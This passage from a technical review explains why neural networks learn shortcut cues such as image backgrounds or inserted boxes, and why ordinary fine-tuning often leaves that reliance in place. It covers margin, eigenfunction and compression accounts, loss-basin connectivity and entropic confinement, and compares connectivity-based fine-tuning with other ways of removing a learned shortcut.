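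Shah and colleagues see this as a problem for the margin explanation. A classifier that combined all the inputs would keep the examples far from its decision boundary, so only a large change to the input could fool it. Small changes to one input could fool the trained networks. But they measure margin as the distance from an example to the boundary. If margin is instead the size of the output relative to the size of the weights, a network can have the largest possible margin and still use only one input.

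### An infinitely wide network that uses one cue

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, prove this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and infinitely many units. In their setting, one input separates the classes with a single threshold, leaving a gap of at least 1 on either side of zero. Any number of other inputs may also predict the label, but each needs more than one threshold to do so. Within each class, the inputs are independent of one another.

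An earlier theorem states that, if training such a network with cross-entropy converges, it reaches the largest possible margin for weights of a given total size. Morwani and colleagues work out which network that is. If the simple input is x1 and its gap is γ, the network's output is proportional to

relu(1 + γ·x1) − relu(1 − γ·x1)

Although the network has infinitely many hidden units, they all end up as copies of only two, and both depend only on the input x1.

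For example, suppose x1 is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while x2 is 0 for one class and either +1 or −1 for the other. Under the theorem's limit on weight size, the best network that uses only x1 gives every example a margin of at least 0.354. The best one that uses only x2 reaches only 0.1, because it needs one unit for x2 = +1, one for x2 = −1, and another to push the output below zero at x2 = 0. If separate units handle the two inputs, moving any weight from x1 to x2 lowers the smallest margin.

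The theorem doesn't cover a simple cue with a narrower gap. It also assumes that training converges and that the starting weights are sized so that the hidden units can change substantially. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) drops the assumption that one threshold can separate the classes. It links what a two-layer network learns early in training to a function of the data that doesn't depend on the number of units.

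Morwani and colleagues also tested real images. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, then trained a network with 100 hidden units on those numbers. One of their datasets was Waterbirds, in which birds appear against land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. The network depended almost entirely on three directions in the 2,048-dimensional space. Swapping the values along those three directions between images lowered its accuracy from 91.9% to 62.5%, while swapping everything else lowered it only to 91.5%. This test doesn't show whether the three directions represent the bird or the background.

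### How large margins can favour a shortcut

Training can favor a shortcut that is right only 90% of the time over a cue that is always right. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen even in a linear model. Each example had 300 numbers. One was the label itself, +1 or −1, another was the shortcut multiplied by 10, and the other 298 were random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model got all of them right, but it scored below 40% on new data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time.

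When the shortcut is multiplied by 10, a weight of 0.1 on it changes the output as much as a weight of 1 on the perfect cue. Cross-entropy training drives a linear model towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, so it favours the shortcut. On the 100 or so examples where the shortcut is wrong, the model gets the right answer by using their random noise, which amounts to memorising them.

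Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the shortcut is large enough and there are few conflict examples and enough noise inputs. They also prove that if every example must have the same margin and there are more examples than inputs, the model can use only the perfect cue. In several image and text tasks, training with losses that discourage very large margins reduced reliance on shortcuts, as the margin explanation predicts.

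### A linear shortcut learned before XOR

The best evidence for the speed explanation is a proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the standard training method and adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. In their setup, each input has d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of x1 and x2, x3 is a shortcut that agrees with the label except on a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and sees new examples at every step.

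The shortcut gets ahead because x3 by itself correlates with the label, so training moves each unit's weight on x3 in a consistent direction from the first step. Neither x1 nor x2 by itself correlates with the label, so a unit learns XOR only to the extent that its weights are already aligned with x1 − x2 or x1 + x2. With random starting weights, that alignment is small, about 1/√d of the unit's total weight. The shortcut and XOR parts of the weights both grow exponentially at first, but the initial gradient on the shortcut part is about √d times larger.

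Once the network follows x3, it gets almost every example right by a growing margin. Examples with large margins contribute very little to further training, so the XOR part almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after as many steps as it would take to learn XOR without a shortcut, accuracy is close to 100% where x3 agrees with the label and close to 0% where it disagrees.

The proof requires conflict examples to be very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. It also covers only a limited training time. In simulations with more conflict examples, the weight on the shortcut rose and then fell. Some units learned XOR around step 500, while others continued to follow the shortcut.

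For a simplified model of a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate when XOR overtakes the shortcut:

time = log(√g / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)·g), where g = log((1 − λ)/λ)

Here s is the initial strength of the XOR part, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With s = 0.01, the time is 12.6 if 10% of examples are in conflict and 59, almost five times as long, if only 1% are. I would not use the formula to predict exact times for a whole network, but it shows why a few conflict examples may have little effect in a short training run.

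### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

The cue a network learns first may not still dominate at the end of training. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) derive both how fast a linear network learns a cue and how much influence the cue has in the end. NTK stands for *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training. The network's error then splits into separate patterns, called *eigenfunctions*, each with a number called its *eigenvalue*. The larger the eigenvalue, the faster that part of the error shrinks and the sooner the network learns the pattern.

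Lim and colleagues assume that the training examples form groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Let p be a group's share of the data, m the length of its average input, and V the average spread within groups. If the groups' average inputs are at right angles to one another, then for squared-error training:

eigenvalue = V + p·m²

final weight = p·m / (V + p·m²)

Here is what the formulas give for two groups with 90% and 10% of the data and m = 1:

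| Spread V | Eigenvalue, large group | Eigenvalue, small group | Final weight, large group | Final weight, small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

With little spread, the network learns the large group's pattern about eight times faster than the small group's, but the two patterns end up with nearly equal weight. With a lot of spread, the speeds are closer, but the large group's pattern ends up with five times greater weight. In this model, speed alone can't explain which cue dominates after long training.

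Lim and colleagues also argue that large margins aren't the only cause of shortcuts. Adding a strong enough penalty on large outputs to cross-entropy gives the same decision boundary as squared error, which still favours the large groups. Puli and colleagues prove that equal margins remove the shortcut, but for different data. Their perfect cue equals the label exactly, so a model can reach zero squared error with that cue alone. In Lim and colleagues' data, every input is noisy, so no linear model reaches zero error, and the most common examples have the most influence.

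On two sets of real images, Waterbirds and CelebA (celebrity photographs), labels based on the shortcut matched the leading eigenfunctions of a pretrained ResNet-18 more closely than the true labels did. However, the shortcut labels were chosen by looking at what trained networks had predicted, so this isn't yet a test of whether the measure can predict a shortcut in advance.

### Accuracy against ease of extraction

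Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separately varied how accurate a cue is (*predictivity*) and how easy it is to extract (*availability*). Their artificial data had two cues, and they made one more available by multiplying it by a constant. Some reliance on a less accurate cue can be justified, so they measured bias by comparing each network's reliance on the cues with that of the statistically best classifier.

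When both cues were 90% accurate, networks relied more on the larger one. They could also be biased towards a less accurate cue if it was large enough, such as an 85% accurate cue 64 times larger than a 90% accurate one, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the shape that covered more pixels. This may partly explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

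Hermann and colleagues also used the neural tangent kernel to derive a rule for wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The network relies more on whichever cue has the larger value of a·μ, where a is the cue's size and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero before scaling. In their data, μ is 1.28 for a 90% cue and 1.04 for an 85% cue, so the network should rely more on the less accurate cue once that cue is more than about 1.24 times as large as the other. The derivation uses several approximations and predicts only which cue the network relies on more, not by how much. The difference could be very small when the ratio of sizes is near 1.24.

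By the same analysis, a linear network has no such bias, and the linear models in Hermann and colleagues' experiments had little. Puli and colleagues' linear model did rely on an enlarged shortcut, but it also had 298 noise inputs that it could use to memorise the exceptions. Hermann and colleagues' models had only the two cues as inputs.

A ResNet-18 showed a similar bias on Waterbirds. As the background became a better predictor of the label in training, the network's accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell far more than the best possible classifier's would. Covering part of the background or removing its colour made this drop smaller.

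### When more data changes the choice

None of these accounts says much about the size of the training set. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts: the rule that predicts the labels, and the corrections needed where the rule is wrong or uncertain. For N examples, the total is

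total bits = length of the rule + N × average bits of correction per example

You pay for the rule once, but for the corrections on every example. A simple, less accurate cue is therefore cheaper for small datasets, and a complex, more accurate cue is cheaper for large ones. The change comes at

N = (length of complex rule − length of simple rule) / (correction bits for simple cue − correction bits for complex cue)

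Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a rule by training networks on increasingly large datasets in which only one cue predicts the label. At each size, they measure how much worse the network does on new examples than a fully trained one, then add up these differences. A cue that takes many examples to learn has a long rule.

### A worked prediction

Suppose you are training a classifier to tell boats from cars, with equal numbers of each. The background gives the right answer for 90% of the photographs, and its rule takes 200 bits. Shape is right for 99%, but its rule takes 3,000 bits. (These lengths are invented for the example.) If a cue is wrong for a fraction e of the examples, the correction costs

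−e·log₂(e) − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

bits per example. That is 0.469 for the background and 0.081 for shape, so shape saves 0.388 bits on every photograph. It has to make up for 2,800 extra bits, which takes 2,800 / 0.388, or about 7,200 photographs.

| Training photographs | Total bits, background | Total bits, shape | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 669 | 3,081 | Background |
| 5,000 | 2,545 | 3,404 | Background |
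| 7,200 | 3,577 | 3,582 | About equal |
| 20,000 | 9,580 | 4,616 | Shape |

The prediction depends strongly on how many photographs have conflicting cues. If the background were right 98% of the time, the predicted switch to shape would come at about 46,000 photographs instead of 7,200. If both cues were right for every photograph, shape would be no more accurate than the background, so no amount of similar data would make the network switch.

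Marty and colleagues tested the account on coloured handwritten digits, using small networks trained to classify whether each digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the correct answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks used colour when trained on little data and shape when trained on more.

In another experiment, more data made the networks less reliable. Shape now predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Colour alone was useless, but a pattern of pixels along the edge of the image showed which of two colour rules applied. Colour and pattern together predicted the label perfectly, though a network had to learn 100 patterns to use them. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to colour and pattern with more data. The networks trained on more data would therefore do worse if the patterns changed after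 training.

The predicted and observed switching points correlated strongly across all settings (0.976), but the predictions required training the same kind of network on each cue separately, which takes many training runs. The networks also switched gradually and used both cues near the switching point, whereas the theory considers only rules that use one cue or the other.

Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 95% cue could be extended to test the compression account. In that data, the simple input carries no information about 10% of the examples, so relying on it adds about 0.1 bits per example to the description of the labels. Networks could learn the banded inputs from a training set of the same size, so the length of that rule is at most roughly one bit per training example. With ten times as much data, the bits saved on the labels should make up for the length of the banded rule,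 and the networks should switch to it. If they still ignored the banded inputs with far more data than that, the compression account would be missing something, possibly that an early shortcut slows the learning of everything else.

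## Why ordinary fine-tuning often leaves the mechanism in place

Lubana and colleagues found that when a classifier relies on a shortcut, fine-tuning it on images without the shortcut often fails to end that reliance, even when the fine-tuned network does well on the new images.

### Fine-tuning on images without the box

They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 with the box in some or all of the images, then continued training for 100 passes through the same images without boxes. They repeated this with several starting values of the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training step. They then aligned the hidden units of the networks before and after fine-tuning, and measured accuracy on the counterfactual test sets along the straight line between the two networks.

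With a small or medium learning rate, accuracy on images with boxes showed no barrier along the line, and the networks at its two ends responded to the box similarly. A large learning rate produced a barrier, and the fine-tuned network ignored the box. When the box had predicted the label in every original training image, however, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and changed the network's response to the box. Results were similar on CIFAR-100 and Dominoes.

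The design follows *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), which found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a basin, have similar internal features and make similar mistakes, while networks trained from random weights do not. Keeping pretrained features is usually an advantage, but here the network also keeps its shortcut.

Lubana and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-18 on only 2,500 images without boxes, at either a medium learning rate (0.01) or a small one (0.001). The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. A network that ignored the box would keep its accuracy when the box is random, and its predictions would match the box only about 10% of the time when the photograph is random.

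| Original images with a box | Medium rate, box random | Medium rate, photograph random | Small rate, box random | Small rate, photograph random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23.6 | 83.4 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| 70% | 27.7 | 78.6 | 16.3 | 91.1 |
| 80% | 37.6 | 63.6 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| 90% | 49.6 | 46.6 | 15.3 | 90.7 |

At the small rate, the networks followed the box about 90% of the time in every row. At the medium rate, they relied on the box less when more of the original images had contained it. This seemingly backwards result fits the second exception.

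### Why the box keeps its influence

Suppose a linear model outputs w1·(box) + w2·(photograph), where box and photograph are numbers computed from the image. A training step changes w1 in proportion to the error times the box value. If the image has no box, that value is zero, so w1 doesn't change, whatever the learning rate. However much fine-tuning on such images improved w2, the model would still respond to a box exactly as before.

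In a deep network, the same weights help process both the box and the photograph, so fine-tuning can alter the response to the box as a side effect. But following the box never gives the wrong answer on the new images, so the training loss does not directly penalize the response. The size of the side effect depends on how much the weights have to change.

This is why the original share of boxes matters. If only 60% of the images had boxes, the network had to learn to recognise photographs for the other 40%. It already does fairly well on images without boxes, and small changes are enough to improve it. A network trained only on images with boxes may have learned nothing about the photographs. Lubana and colleagues explain the second exception by saying that the network has no mechanism to reuse on the new images, so fine-tuning has to build one. The medium-rate results on CIFAR-10 suggest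 that the effect is gradual, although the Dominoes results show no such trend.

Fine-tuning has even less effect when the new data still contains the shortcut. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined a vision transformer for chest X-rays in which one internal component responded to text printed in the corners of the images. The component originally did this on 123 images. It still did so on 121 of them after the whole network was fine-tuned, and on 122 after only the last two layers and the classifier were fine-tuned. The text was correlated with disease in the fine-tuning data, so using it still helped. The failure was due to the data as much as to fine-tuning, and a larger learning rate would not obviously have fixed it.

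### What a large learning rate costs

A large learning rate may remove the reliance on the box, but it also damages what the network has learned about photographs. When Lubana and colleagues tried one with the 2,500 clean images, the networks became largely invariant to the box, but their accuracy on images without boxes was often so poor that the researchers left out the figures. The researchers compare the result to training from scratch.

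Training from scratch on the same 2,500 images gave much lower accuracy than fine-tuning. A new ResNet-18 reached 47.5% on CIFAR-10 without boxes, compared with 75.7% for a network first trained with boxes in 60% of the images and then fine-tuned at the medium rate. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 16.5% and 44.4%. The new networks ignored the box because they had never seen one. With plenty of clean images, the accuracy gap would be smaller, and you could simply train a new network.

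Larger pretrained networks also lose test accuracy when they leave the basin. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. They then repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, saving a network at the end of each cycle. With low rates and short cycles, the saved networks stayed in one basin. With high rates and long cycles, a barrier appeared between the first network and the fifth, and test accuracy fell the most. Training accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the networks were overfitting the new data and losing the benefit of pretraining. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave open whether every route out of the basin lowers test accuracy or only the ones they tried. They also didn't test which cues the networks used.

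### When a network's basin is settled

A fine-tuned network usually shares a basin with its starting point because it starts late, after the sensitive part of training is over. The best evidence comes from a branching experiment by Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two identical copies.
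3. Finish training both, giving each its own random order of the data and its own random alterations of the images.
4. Measure the error along the straight line between the two finished networks.

They repeated this for many values of k and counted the copies as linearly connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points. The table shows how much shared training each network needed, judged by test error.

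| Network | Data | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, copies that separated at the start had a barrier so high that the networks midway between them did no better than guessing. The ImageNet results are less clear-cut than the table suggests, because the barrier in training error lasted longer. For Inception-v3, it never fell below the threshold within the tested range.

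The state of the network at the split matters, not just the training time remaining. Copies that separate later have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues tested whether this could explain the result. They gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, with the learning rate reset to its starting value. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

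Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made the test more sensitive. They changed one copy slightly at the split, then trained both on the same data in the same order. For a ResNet-20 at the very start of training, a tiny change to a single weight produced a barrier, and aligning the hidden units didn't reduce it. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, producing a barrier took a change about a tenth the size of the network's starting weights. Lower learning rates early in training and larger batches made the outcome more stable.

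After the early phase of training, a network's outputs change approximately in proportion to changes in its weights, which may explain why later copies are connected by a straight line. If this were exactly true, the network halfway between two copies would output the average of their outputs, and averaging outputs can't create a barrier. Early in training, the hidden units change what they respond to, so the approximation fails and averaging the weights can produce a network quite different from either copy.

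The same argument applies to a network before and after gentle fine-tuning. If the weights stay in the region where the approximation holds, there is no loss barrier on the straight line between the two networks. But the argument is only approximate, and researchers don't agree on a full explanation. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, argues that the common theories fail and proposes another, based on the directions in which each layer's weights stretch their input most.

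Language models are a partial exception. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned BERT networks from one pretrained model and found that they ended up in a few basins rather than one. Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning was generally much more stable than training from random weights, but that more pretraining made barriers larger for some language tasks.

The branching experiments used the same training data throughout and didn't test which mechanism each network used. They show that a network settles into a basin early in training, but not that it settles on a cue at the same time.

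### How noise turns curvature into a force

A low-loss path often leads out of the basin, and gradient descent would have no slope to climb if it followed one. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab offer an explanation for why training stays put in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. They start with a valley that has a completely flat floor. Let y be the position along the valley and x the distance from the middle of the floor. The loss is

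loss = ½·g(y)·x²

where g(y) is the curvature of the valley's sides at position y. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor. Without noise, a network on the floor would stay where it was.

Training is noisy because each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. Let T be the strength of the noise, which is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If the network moves across the valley much faster than along it, we can work out the effect in four steps:

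1. At a given y, the noise pushes the network off the floor and the sides push it back. The average of x² settles at T/g(y), so the network strays less where the sides are steep.
2. Away from the floor, the loss also slopes along the valley, because g changes with y. The force along the valley is −½·g′(y)·x², where g′(y) is the rate at which the curvature changes.
3. Replacing x² with its average gives a force of −(T/2)·g′(y)/g(y), which points towards lower curvature.
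4. This is the force that a floor of height (T/2)·ln g(y) would produce.

Physicists call this an *entropic* force. It comes from how much room the network has to move, not from the loss. The average loss is T/2 at every point along the valley, so a plot of the loss would not show the force.

Di Carlo and colleagues give the height as T·ln g(y), but for the loss above it should be ½T·ln g(y). *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) obtains the factor of ½ for the same kind of valley by adding up the probability of every position across the valley. The formula without the ½ is correct for a valley with two equally steep directions across it.

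Now suppose the curvature doubles. With one steep direction, the effective height rises by (T/2)·ln 2, or about 0.35T. In the long run, the probability of finding the network at a given point is proportional to exp(−height/T), so it falls by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. That is a weak effect, but a real network has many directions, and the factors multiply:

| Directions in which curvature doubles | Rise in effective height | Probability falls by a factor of |
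|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35T | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.69T | 2 |
| 20 | 6.9T | 1,024 |
| 100 | 35T | about 10^15 |

An entropic force can also stop a network from moving downhill. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) calls this "entropic trapping". If T is 0.01 and the curvature in one direction doubles with every unit of distance along the valley, the force is strong enough to stop the network on any downhill slope gentler than about 0.0035. The network could therefore fail to reach a better solution even if a gently descending path leads to it.

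### What happened to networks placed on a path

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this force in real networks. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and connected pairs of them with AutoNEB, which lowers the loss along a chain of points and adds points wherever the loss between two neighbours is too high. The loss along the finished paths was low, often lower than at the ends.

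The curvature rose sharply away from the ends, both in the steepest direction and summed over all directions. For one path, estimates of the curvature in many separate directions all shifted upwards. This matters more than a rise in one direction because the force in the toy model adds up over directions. The lower loss doesn't explain the higher curvature, because the loss fell only near the start of the path and then stayed about level while the curvature kept rising.

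Curvature depends on how the weights are scaled, but Di Carlo and colleagues point out that this objection is weaker here. Training updates the actual weights, so the curvature at those weights affects how they change.

They then placed networks at points along a path and trained them with SGD. After every 15 steps, they moved each network back to the nearest point on the path, because otherwise it drifted off the path. The networks moved back to the nearer end, and those that started farther from that end took longer. The networks returned even though the loss rose slightly on the way, so the entropic force was stronger than the slope of the loss.

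As expected, more noise sped up the return. It was faster with smaller batches and with larger learning rates, even after allowing for the longer steps those rates produce. Momentum and Adam, two common modifications of SGD, strengthened the drift.

In the simplest version of the model, where the floor is flat, the time to return should be proportional to the batch size, but the measured time grew roughly exponentially. This may be because the slope of the loss was pushing against the entropic force. As the batch grows, the entropic force weakens while the slope stays the same, so the two come closer to cancelling.

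Many low-loss paths can join the same two networks, and AutoNEB favours some over others, so the rise in curvature might be a side effect of the method. To check this, Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the branching experiment with ResNet-20 and measured the curvature along the straight lines between copies, where it also rose in the middle. As the copies shared more of their training, the loss barrier disappeared before the rise in curvature did. A ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

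### From ordinary training runs to different mechanisms

The networks at the ends of these paths came from ordinary training runs with different seeds. Nobody tested which cues they used, and they may all have used the same ones. Lubana and colleagues did connect networks with different mechanisms, but they didn't measure the curvature along their curves. The curvature plausibly rises there too, but these results don't establish that.

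The drift experiment also differs from fine-tuning in the data. Di Carlo and colleagues kept training on the same kind of images throughout, so both ends of each path were good solutions. Fine-tuning on images without boxes changes the loss. A barrier measured on images with boxes need not block fine-tuning, because fine-tuning no longer minimizes the loss on those images. Lubana and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning must cross a loss barrier to reach a mechanism of different complexity, but a barrier measured on the old data along the straight line doesn't show that.

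A direct test would take a low-loss curve between a network that uses the box and one that ignores it, measure the curvature along it, and train networks from several points on it with different batch sizes, tracking their accuracy with the box randomised. If the networks drifted to the nearer end, confinement would be helping to preserve the mechanism. Confinement would preserve good mechanisms as well as bad ones, because the force depends only on curvature.

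### Why a large learning rate can still help a network escape

A larger learning rate sent networks back to the end of the path faster in the path experiment, while a large learning rate got them away from where they started in the fine-tuning experiment. These results don't necessarily conflict, because stronger noise doesn't make escape less likely in the toy model. On a flat floor, the height of the entropic barrier and the network's ability to climb it are both proportional to T. These cancel, so the probabilities in the table don't depend on T. Doubling T makes everything happen twice as fast, including the drift back and the rare crossings.

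The toy model also assumes small steps, and a large learning rate breaks that assumption. In a direction with curvature λ, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ. If η is greater than 2/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last. With λ = 50, the limit is 0.04. At η = 0.01, the distance halves with each step. At η = 0.1, it grows fourfold with each step, so a distance of 0.001 becomes about 1 after five steps.

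In a linear model, this growth would continue without end, but *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) shows that a neural network can recover. The authors call this the "catapult" effect and conjecture that ReLU networks can survive learning rates up to about 12/λ, which is 0.24 in this example. *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults* (2023) finds that a catapult requires a network near a minimum and a learning rate high enough to make that minimum unstable, but not so high that training diverges. Fine-tuning with a large learning rate can easily meet both conditions.

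*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that curvature grows when the learning rate falls towards the end of pretraining, and that a model that starts fine-tuning with higher curvature is more sensitive to the fine-tuning learning rate. Lubana and colleagues also lowered the learning rate during the original training, from 0.1 to 0.001, so they may have left their networks in regions too sharply curved for a large fine-tuning rate, although they don't report the curvature.

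The path experiment would not have shown such an escape, because Di Carlo and colleagues returned each network to the path every 15 steps. The network could move towards either end but couldn't leave sideways.

Changing the batch size would help separate the two effects in fine-tuning. A smaller batch increases the noise without changing the 2/λ limit. If small batches at a low learning rate also removed the reliance on the box, noise alone could be enough. If only a high learning rate worked, overshooting would be the more likely explanation.

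## How to move a trained network to a better mechanism

Fine-tuning on images without the box often fails because the response to the box has no direct effect on the new training loss. To change the mechanism reliably, you have to make that response matter during training. The methods below all need:

- a known cue that you want the network to ignore
- a small labelled dataset in which that cue is missing or doesn't predict the label
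- counterfactual test sets, kept out of training, to check the result

### Removing the cue or balancing it

It matters a great deal whether the small dataset lacks the cue or contains it in random combinations with the labels. Take the earlier linear model, w1·(box) + w2·(photograph). Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and the photograph value always equals it. The squared-error loss then depends on the box as follows:

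| Data | Loss | Effect of training on w1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original: box equals the label | (w1 + w2 − 1)² | Can settle anywhere, if w2 makes up the rest |
| Cue removed: box is 0 | (w2 − 1)² | None |
| Cue balanced: box is +1 or −1 at random | (w2 − 1)² + w1² | Drives it to 0 |

Balanced data is the better choice if you can get it, because relying on the box then increases the loss. But the data has to include conflict inputs, such as boats on roads, and you may have very few of those. *DDB* (2025) describes a way to make more with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, starting from 20 to 40 examples of the rare combination in each class.

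### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues designed *connectivity-based fine-tuning* (CBFT) for the harder case, where the small dataset doesn't contain the cue. The method is based on their conjecture that two networks use different mechanisms if there is a loss barrier on the straight line between them. If so, pushing a network away from its old weights until a barrier appears should change its mechanism.

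CBFT uses the small clean dataset together with the original training data, in which the cue predicts the label. Let θ be the weights being trained, θC the fixed weights of the old network, and K the number of classes. The method minimises

clean loss + barrier term + (matching term)/K

where

clean loss = cross-entropy of θ on the clean images

barrier term = average over t of |1 − cross-entropy of (1 − t)·θ + t·θC on the original images|

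matching term = sum over classes of ‖average representation of the original images − average representation of the clean images‖²

The clean loss trains the network to give the correct labels without the cue.

The barrier term is smallest when the loss on the original images is 1 all along the line to the old network. This is a moderate barrier, since a cross-entropy of 1 means giving the correct label a probability of about 37%, and guessing among ten classes gives 2.3. The method needs a limit like this because cross-entropy has no upper bound.

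The matching term compares the network's average activations in its last hidden layer for images with and without the cue. It compares each class separately because, if the box shifts the representation of cats in one direction and that of planes in another, an average over all classes could hide both shifts. Comparing averages doesn't require two versions of the same photograph, but the representations of individual images can still differ when the averages match.

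For each barrier-term update, you draw a random t, mix the two sets of weights, and compute the mixed network's loss on the original images. You then multiply the gradient by 1 − t, θ's share of the mixture, and use the result to update θ. These updates alternate with updates for the matching term.

The values of t come from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1. Lubana and colleagues chose this distribution to put the barrier near the middle of the line, but the distribution is fairly flat. About 12% of draws fall in the middle tenth of the line and 8% in the tenth nearest the new network. The factor 1 − t further increases the influence of draws near the new network.

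The barrier term therefore rewards the new network for doing badly on the original images, as well as for raising a barrier between two good networks. At the start of fine-tuning, the old and new networks are the same, so the line between them has no length, and the loss can rise only if the new network gets worse on those images. The term also doesn't align the hidden units. As with the XOR networks, swapping two units can create a barrier without changing any output, so in principle a network could satisfy this term and keep its mechanism.

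### The test with 2,500 clean images

Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 47,500 images, a fixed share of which had the cue, and kept 2,500 clean images, without the cue, for the second stage. They ran CBFT for 20 passes with an initial learning rate of 0.01 and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and two other methods that use the clean images.

The first method is last-layer retraining, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). You replace the network's last layer with a randomly initialized one and train only that layer.

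The other method also trains the last layer first, but then fine-tunes the whole network. It comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), who found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that training all the weights at once can damage good pretrained features. They report that in their tests, the method gave 10% better accuracy than full fine-tuning on data unlike the training set, and 1% better on similar data.

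Here are the results on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original images had the box, averaged over three runs. The last row is for a new network trained only on the 2,500 clean images.

| Method | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
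| Last layer, then the rest | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| Training from scratch | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

CBFT is the method that targeted the box in the earlier comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. When the box appeared on a random photograph, 83.4% of answers matched the box after medium-rate fine-tuning, compared with 8.75% after CBFT. CBFT lowered accuracy on images without boxes by 1.6 points.

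Neither of the other two methods came close to CBFT, although retraining the last layer did reduce reliance on the box somewhat.

### Where the results fall short

Lubana and colleagues describe the representations that CBFT produces as "completely invariant" to the presence of cues. That is nearly true on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. These are CBFT's results there:

| Original images with a box | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
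|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
| 70% | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| 80% | 34.6 | 69.3 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| 90% | 28.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |

Guessing among a hundred classes would give 1% in the last column. With boxes in 90% of the original images, the networks clearly still used the box. They followed it on 46.0% of images with a random photograph, and adding the correct box to a photograph raised accuracy from 28.5% to 72.9%. One likely difficulty is that 2,500 clean images provide only 25 examples of each class, compared with 250 on CIFAR-10.

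In the 90% row, small-rate fine-tuning (30.9%) and training the last layer first (19.6%) both followed the box less often than CBFT did. But both had accuracy below 5% when the box was random, so their networks hadn't learned to ignore it. A low score in the last column is a good result only if accuracy stays high when the cue is random.

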